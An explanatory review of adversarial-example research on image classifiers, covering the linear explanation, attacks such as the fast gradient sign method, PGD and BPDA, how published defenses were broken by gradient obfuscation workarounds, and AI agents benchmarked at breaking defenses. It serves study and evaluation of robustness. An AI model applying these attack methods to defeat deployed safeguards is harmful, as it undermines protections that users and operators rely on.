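# How adversarial machine learning researchers judge whether adversarial examples can be solved

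## The discovery and the linear explanation, 2013 to 2015

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that labeled the original correctly mislabels the copy, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of this weakness in neural networks since 2013 and have tried to remove it ever since. They still disagree about whether they can, and much of that disagreement comes from their different views of its cause.

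Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel in each color) and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". These probabilities depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer picks a loss, a single number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The developer then uses calculus to compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction opposite the gradient, which lowers the loss.

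The same calculation can be applied to the input. With the weights held fixed, it gives a gradient that shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. An attacker who can read the model's weights and compute its gradients (a white-box attack) only has to change the pixels in those directions.

Without some limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits how far any one pixel value may move. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 numbers per picture. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the range. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust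 accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their experiments had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

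### The discovery

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and six colleagues searched numerically for small changes to images that would flip a network's answer. The search reliably succeeded, and on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the altered pictures looked identical to the originals. Random changes caused far fewer errors.

The strangest finding was transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. It occurred between networks with different architectures, and even between networks trained on different sets of images. If each network just had its own accidental defects, there would be no reason for them to coincide.

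Szegedy and colleagues had no detailed explanation, but they offered an analogy with the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier gets a perfect score on any random test, even though there is an error right next to every test case. In this picture, adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets that ordinary data never hits. The reason suggested in 2013 for why training would produce such pockets was that deep networks are highly nonlinear, meaning that their output can change sharply between neighboring inputs.

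### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), two of the same researchers argued the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Their argument starts with a model that really is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, which gives a score w·x. Now add a change η to the input:

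w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker controls only the last term and may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score the most, the attacker increases each input that has a positive weight by ε and decreases each input that has a negative weight by ε, so η = ε sign(w). Every product in the sum is then positive, and with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the score shifts by εmn. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

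For a CIFAR-sized input with n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the adversarial change shifts the score by 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. If the model converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a shift from −4.8 to +4.8 raises that probability from under 1% to over 99%. If the sign of each pixel's change is instead random and the size stays the same, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. With weights of equal size, that shift is 8/255 × 0.1 × √3,072, or about 0.17, which is 55 times smaller. This is why a model can classify a picture correctly despite a lot of random noise but misclassify it after an adversarial change no bigger than the noise.

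Deep networks are not linear models. But engineers build them largely from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, passes its weighted sum through unchanged when the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as roughly linear around a given picture and let its gradient play the role of w:

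η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the picture and y its correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, which requires a single gradient computation instead of the long search used in the 2013 attack.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack with a budget of 0.25 gave a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with one score per digit) an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%. These budgets are not small by later standards. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels, so it cannot be compared directly with the later budget of 8/255.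 On ImageNet, however, a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to change a large network's answer.

The linear account also offered an explanation for transfer. If the direction of the change matters but its exact endpoint does not, adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the network's output along the sign direction and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches rather than in scattered pockets. Networks that learn the same task should end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one should also cause errors in another. To test this, they took adversarial examples made for the maxout network and looked at the cases where a second model also erred. In those cases, the linear softmax model gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network, whose units respond only near one particular point,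 did so 54.3% of the time. They conceded that the linear account leaves part of transfer unexplained.

### The first attempt at a fix

The attack took little compute, which made it practical to train a model on adversarial examples generated against its current weights, a method called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean digits and freshly attacked ones equally in the loss. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on randomly perturbed digits.

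| Training of the maxout network | Error under the fast gradient sign attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| On adversarial examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| On noise of exactly ±ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| On noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |

Noise barely helped, as expected from the cancellation in the worked example. Adversarial training helped a lot and even lowered the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, but the model still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence.

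The 17.9% figure is somewhat suspect because it was measured with the same one-step attack used to train the network. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that networks trained this way do not withstand attacks that take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Adversarial training with multi-step attacks came later and did better. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that one-step training can lower the loss without making the network robust, by distorting the loss surface so that the one-step gradient points in a harmless direction while damaging changes remain close by.

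Two of the 2014 figures together suggest that part of the apparent gain came from a weaker attack, though neither is proof alone. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network produced 19.6% error on the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made for the defended network itself, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. Examples made for the defended network fooled the undefended one only 40.9% of the time.

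Other remedies did worse. Averaging twelve networks left the error on attacked digits at 91.1%. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, had an error of 97.5%. The RBF network mislabeled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, so low confidence was at least a sign that an answer might be wrong. Such networks generalize poorly, however, and when Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper models on similar lines, those with enough RBF behavior to resist attack could not fit even the training data well.

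Goodfellow and colleagues thought the problem was solvable in principle for deep networks, if training could be made to find a robust solution. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including a robust one. A purely linear model cannot do this, because it cannot keep its output constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels. They blamed the difficulty on the preference for models that train easily: "Ease of optimization has come at the cost of models that are easily misled." More powerful optimization methods, they suggested, might one day train more nonlinear models and escape this tradeoff, but they also allowed that the model families in use might be fundamentally flawed.

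### How well the explanation held up

If that diagnosis were right, networks should be close to linear between a picture and its adversarial copy, and robust networks should be less linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the first prediction and incidentally found evidence on the second. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear along any straight line through the input space, and they devised a method to compute exactly where each linear piece begins and ends. They then compared the line from a picture to its fast gradient sign copy with the line from the same picture to a copy with a random change of the same size.

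The adversarial line crossed more linear pieces per unit of distance than the random line, by a median factor of 1.78 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.36 for MNIST. Neighboring pieces can have nearly the same slope, so crossing many of them doesn't necessarily mean the network bends much. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network is nearly linear at this range.

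The evidence also went against the second prediction, since the more robust networks were usually more linear. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had about 3.4 times as many linear pieces along the adversarial line as a network trained with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds on the worst case, and about 1.5 times as many as one trained against multi-step attacks. On MNIST, however, the multi-step network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one.

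The m in εmn, which is the average size of the weights, resolves the apparent paradox. Only a large perturbation can change the output of a linear function with small weights by much, and no perturbation can change the output of a flat one. A network is vulnerable when its output has a steep slope in some direction, whether or not that slope is constant. The 2014 advice to look for more nonlinear models therefore does not follow from the εmn calculation of the same year.

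The arithmetic behind the linear explanation has held up better. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with random weights is essentially linear over the relevant distance, and that one gradient step is enough to flip its output. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir measured adversarially trained networks and found them almost linear up to the perturbation budget, with larger departures in adversarial directions than in random ones. Their attack chooses which wrong label to aim for as if the network were linear, dividing the gap between two labels' scores by how fast the gap closes. It matched every success of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, and succeeded on a few more images. On ImageNet it took about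 a fifth of the time AutoAttack did.

The role of input size is less settled. Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score w·x also grows with n, so the attacker's relative advantage stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, giving about 51 times as many inputs, and a linear classifier still failed at roughly the same change per pixel. But enlarging a digit mostly duplicates pixels, so the score and the attack's effect on it are almost bound to grow together. When the contributions to the score largely cancel, as in the coin-flip case, the score grows only with √n, and the attacker's relative advantage increases with n. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested various architectures on image datasets of many sizes and consistently found adversarial examples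 easier to construct as the number of inputs rose. They don't settle whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

Tanay and Griffin's second objection is harder to answer. They created two classes of pictures, both with random noise in the left half, one with a black right half and the other with a white one. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh every pixel in the right half equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn black into white, which would change a person's answer too. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples. Whether small pushes add up to an error that people would not make depends on which patterns the training data lead the model to rely on. Later work on non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation, studied these patterns as a possible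 cause.

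## Broken defenses and slow progress on images, 2016 to 2026

Researchers proposed defenses without first agreeing on what causes adversarial examples. An early defense was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. It seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns a raw score for each label into a probability. Distillation made the raw scores much larger. If the top score leads the others by 100, for example, the top label's probability differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so the attack can't use the gradient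 to choose which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then produced the wrong label they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

Carlini continued to break defenses for much of the next decade. In 2017 he and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, in 2018 they and Anish Athalye overcame seven more defenses, and in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, and remarked that the field no longer regards breaking any single defense as a research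 contribution.

### How defenses hide the gradient

Most of the 2018 failures came from relying on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design kept attackers from getting a useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors of all nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly.

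A gradient is *shattered* when it is missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding shatters gradients. Its inventors, following the linear explanation, wanted to make the network less linear, so they replaced each pixel with a row of on/off values. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense to get the network's answer, but substituted a similar smooth function when they computed the gradient. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), cut robust accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

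*Stochastic* gradients come from defenses that randomize the picture or the network, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. One defense resized and padded each picture at random, and its inventors called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

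*Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop, for instance to make a picture more likely under a generative model. The gradient has to pass back through every step. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to 0.00003 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. The attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop or search only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged. PixelDefend, a defense of this type, fell from a reported 46% accuracy under attack to 9%.

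None of these designs removes the adversarial examples, because the gradient is only a way to search for them. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to one of eight evenly spaced levels. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But if an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and pixel values are evenly spread, about 44% of pixels are close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across. Each of those then jumps by 1/7 of the range, more than four times the attacker's limit. The rounding therefore makes the gradient useless to the attacker, but it may also make the network easier to fool.

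Attackers can also find the errors without the defended network's gradient, by making adversarial examples for another network and relying on transfer. This cut the adversarially trained thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while its inventors' own white-box attack had cut it only to 80%. A white-box attack that does worse than transfer is a warning sign, and it also appeared in the 2014 figures for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, or an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image.

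### Easy to test, easy to get wrong

In principle, testing a defense is simple. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Training and attacking use the same gradient calculation. In ordinary software, by contrast, people have to look for bugs one at a time.

Yet researchers kept overrating their own defenses, partly because an attack that fails due to a bug gives the same result as a defense that works, and the people running the attack want it to fail. It is also harder to show that no attack succeeds than to find one that does. Athalye and colleagues therefore asked for adaptive attacks, designed after the defense is final and with full knowledge of how it works. Testing a defense against a fixed list of old attacks only shows that it stops those attacks.

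Sabre, a defense that cleans up a picture before classifying it, was published in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the results were mathematically impossible. Sabre's reported accuracy was about 93% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture solid gray. On speech recordings, the model's reported accuracy rose from 84% to as much as 96% when it was attacked.

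Carlini traced the problem to a line of evaluation code that replaced a good gradient with a bad one. With that line removed, robust accuracy was 0%. The inventors responded by adding a rounding step, with a faulty gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples, and Carlini broke that too. In their third version, rounding made the gradient zero, and the defense appeared to be 90% robust. Carlini disabled the rounding during the search, restored it for the final test, and reduced accuracy to 0% the day the code was released. Against the fourth version, the inventors' own attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by putting a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. The talk includes what appears to be the same demonstration, in which a one-character change takes a model with 92% clean accuracy to 5% under attack.

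Sabre's inventors replied that they had used "adaptive attacks" to mean picking the best existing attack for each image, and that designing an attack specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. Carlini also faulted the reviewers for being drawn more to a claim of near-perfect robustness than to a marginal gain.

Some researchers now run the adaptive attack themselves, and it still breaks defenses. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a model reading web-shop pages and defended by JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. Athalye and colleagues had broken JPEG compression, along with other defenses, eight years earlier.

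AI agents can now do part of this work unaided. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, tests agents on 51 working implementations of published defenses, plus 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. It counts a defense as broken if an agent gets robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. In March 2025 the best agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. It mostly failed before any real attack began, getting 31 defenses to run in a usable form and computing a gradient through only 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. In the paper's final version, from July 2025, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Those models are more than a year old, so the figures are a lower bound on what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026),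 their algorithms for attacking language models outperformed more than thirty earlier ones.

### What held

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claims of two of the nine ICLR defenses, and both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who in 2017 wrote the aim of training as a contest between two players:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

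Inside the brackets, an attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss L the most on a picture x with label y, without moving any pixel by more than ε. Outside them, the developer picks the weights θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average (E) over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps, with any pixel that overshoots the budget pulled back to the limit:

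δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

A typical recipe today uses ten steps of α = 2/255, which makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as usual.

Adversarial training leaves the gradient usable, so its robustness does not depend on hiding the gradient from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for the Madry network on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists it at 44.04%. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, whose four attacks include improved versions of projected gradient descent and one attack that uses no gradients. It also records any lower figure obtained with an adaptive attack. Years of stronger attacks have thus lowered the network's measured accuracy by about three percentage points, while most competing defenses from 2018 fell to zero or close to it.

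Still, the evidence for adversarial training is only a record of failed attacks, whereas a certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the answer. The best-known method for large pictures is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture has little effect on the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here length is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%,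 the guarantee extends to a length of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Moving every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 amounts to a length of 1.74, which is beyond the guarantee. More noise would extend the guarantee for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. Methods that compute bounds for the per-pixel budget directly also lose a lot of accuracy. One such network on RobustBench has provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

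In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini nonetheless called certified robustness on ImageNet the most surprising result. The only other progress Carlini recognized was that researchers now knew how to evaluate a defense correctly, "if you try hard". The rest of the talk was gloomy. Image generators had improved dramatically since 2014, but the vulnerability to adversarial examples discovered in 2013 remained. Carlini said that AES, a standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas adversarial machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

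The comparison is somewhat unfair. A cipher's designers can choose any function that scrambles the data well enough, and they can keep a key secret. A classifier has to match human judgments of what a cat looks like, which nobody can write down as a formula, and a white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier.

### The best defenses

A record of broken papers may say more about weak papers than about the problem. Carlini has heard this objection and answers it with the progress of the leaders. These are the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench by year, at a budget of 8/255:

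| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Carlini says that in 2020 the trend in robust accuracy looked roughly linear and pointed to about 90% by 2024. Accuracy rose by 22 points in the two years to 2020 but by only 8 in the next four. Carlini calls this a plateau, which is a little strong, but two points a year is slow for tiny images in ten classes. On RobustBench's harder CIFAR-100 track, which has a hundred classes, the best figure is 42.66%.

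The 2024 leader is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different leader, MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack. MeanSparse is the Bartoldson network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Under an attack that used BPDA to get past this operation, MeanSparse scored 73.10%, slightly less than the network without it, so the apparent gain came from a hidden gradient.

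In April 2026, RobustBench had no model newer than 2024, but at least one later result exists. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaced the final layer of the Bartoldson network and reported 76.4% robust accuracy, up from 74.1% for the original under the same tests. Clean accuracy fell to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obfuscates gradients and built a special attack to compensate. Given what happened to MeanSparse, a 2.3-point gain from such a design is weak evidence of progress until other people have attacked it.

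Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% right, so a robust model that gets 93.6% right makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. Across 98 robust models, Bunzel found an average shortfall of 12.0 points against the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

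### What "solved" would mean

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the loss to a formula:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants, some of which they adjusted for the quality of the pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and leave only E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% even when the training pictures are as good as real ones. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their own record-setting model used a little over 10²¹. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it extrapolates across nearly nine orders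 of magnitude, and it applies only to current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation by choosing better sizes for the network and its training set.

To find out what caused the ceiling, the researchers asked three members of their team to label the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled their best model. The three often mislabeled them too. If people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had left some unrecognizable and made others clearly show an object of the wrong class. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network, so 90.46% is weak evidence of how well people would do against an attack built to fool people.

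But if some permitted changes really do turn a horse into something else, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong goal, because even a model that classified pictures exactly as people do would fall short of it. A more sensible goal is to match human accuracy on the pictures that still match their labels. With the 727 invalid pictures excluded, the best model scores 79.49% and people score about 96.46%. The invalid pictures account for 28% of the model's errors on the full benchmark, and the other 72% are on pictures that people can still recognize.

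## Explanations based on data and perception, 2019 to 2026

People can still recognize most of the pictures that fool the best networks, so the networks must be relying on something that people don't use. In 2019, Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, which had introduced the min-max form of adversarial training, argued that networks use real but faint patterns in photographs that predict the label (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). Networks learn these patterns because doing so raises accuracy, and attackers then reverse them.

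### Features an attacker can reverse

The definitions cover a task with two labels, where y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ:

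E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful *non-robust* feature passes the first test with a ρ well above zero but fails the second even with γ = 0, so under attack it points to the wrong label on average.

In an invented example, a classifier has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). The animal's outline gives a reading of +1 or −1 that matches the label 90% of the time. The fur gives 400 texture readings, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single texture reading has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the average of all 400 has the right sign 97.7% of the time because much of the noise cancels out.

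An attacker who can change every reading by up to 0.2 can't flip the sign of the outline reading, which still gives 90% accuracy. But the attacker can move the texture average from around 0.1y to around −0.1y, which cuts the texture's accuracy from 97.7% to 2.3%. In terms of the formulas, the outline's usefulness falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the texture's from 0.89 to −0.89. Training for accuracy alone favors the texture. The most accurate classifier combines both, but it gives the texture so much weight that the attack cuts its accuracy from 98.8% to under 7%.

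As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here the classifier has learned its task correctly, since the texture is the better evidence.

### Two experiments with altered training sets

Nobody can list a real network's features this neatly, so Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images and looked at what new networks learned from them.

In the first experiment, the researchers took an adversarially trained network and treated the signals in its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training picture, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same signals as the original. They gave the result the original's label. Because they had chosen the starting picture without regard to that label, whatever remained of it should not help predict the label. They then trained a new network on this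 "robustified" dataset in the ordinary way, without any attacks. The new network had good accuracy on unaltered test pictures and some robustness to attacks. A network trained on a control dataset, made the same way from an ordinary network, also had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

How much robustness the method gives depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10:

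| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on normal pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, on normal pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

These robust accuracies come from a single attack, so they are not comparable with RobustBench's. The robustified dataset clearly helps at 3/255 but does no better than the control at the usual budget of 8/255.

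The second experiment is stranger. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class, and made a small adversarial change that caused an ordinary network to see that class. Then they relabeled the picture as the target class. To a person, the new dataset looks simply mislabeled, with dogs called frogs and ships called trucks. Yet networks trained on it could classify normal test pictures correctly much of the time:

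| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class set by a fixed shift of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. If the adversarial changes were just noise that happened to fool one network, a new network would learn nothing from them about real frogs. The fixed shift is the harder test because the visible content of every picture is misleading. A network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would get nearly every normal picture wrong.

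*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initial skeptics, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabeling result. But Goh suspected that changing a picture toward "frog" might also add faint traces of robust frog features. To test this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), he trained a linear classifier on the relabeled pictures using only ten provably robust features. After training on the random labels, it reached 23.5% on normal pictures, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but 88% matches the figure for the ImageNet subset.) After training on the shifted labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is the stronger evidence even though it is lower.

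Another respondent, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn a task from another model's mistakes, or from its predictions on unrelated pictures. So the relabeled data might work only because they let one network copy another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they would expect copying, since a copied pattern helps on normal pictures only if it is useful there. The experiment also works between different architectures, so the new network isn't just recovering the old one's weights. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle how much the patterns depend on the data and how much on the way these networks process pictures.

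The feature account also explains transfer. Networks trained on the same task learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. The account predicts this trend, but five architectures are only weak evidence for it.

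### Accuracy and human priors

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are trained only for accuracy. This training does not favor features like ears or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. The researchers called adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon" because people choose which changes should not matter. They wrote that robustness will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process".

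"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" gives an exact analysis of a simple task, telling apart points drawn from two Gaussian distributions. An ordinary classifier learns its measure of distance from the data, so it treats a step as large if the data vary little in that direction. The attacker's budget counts a step the same in every direction. The damage from an attack comes from the mismatch between these two measures, and adversarial training makes the classifier use a blend of them. In effect, it adds the prior assumption that small pixel changes don't matter. This need not reduce accuracy. The paper also describes a task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust.

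Later studies have extended the account and disputed parts of it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust features in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures that robust networks handle better than ordinary networks do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead even without an attacker. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only in supervised training, where the network learns from labels. If so, they are shortcuts for that kind of training rather than generally useful facts about images.

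### Adversarial bugs

Despite the title of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples can have other causes. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built some that do. The attack pushed one network toward a wrong label while pushing ten other networks, trained on the same task, toward the right one. With a budget of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, against 52.1% for a standard attack. The examples also contained nothing useful for a new network to learn. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5% of normal pictures correctly, against 23.7% with standard adversarial examples.

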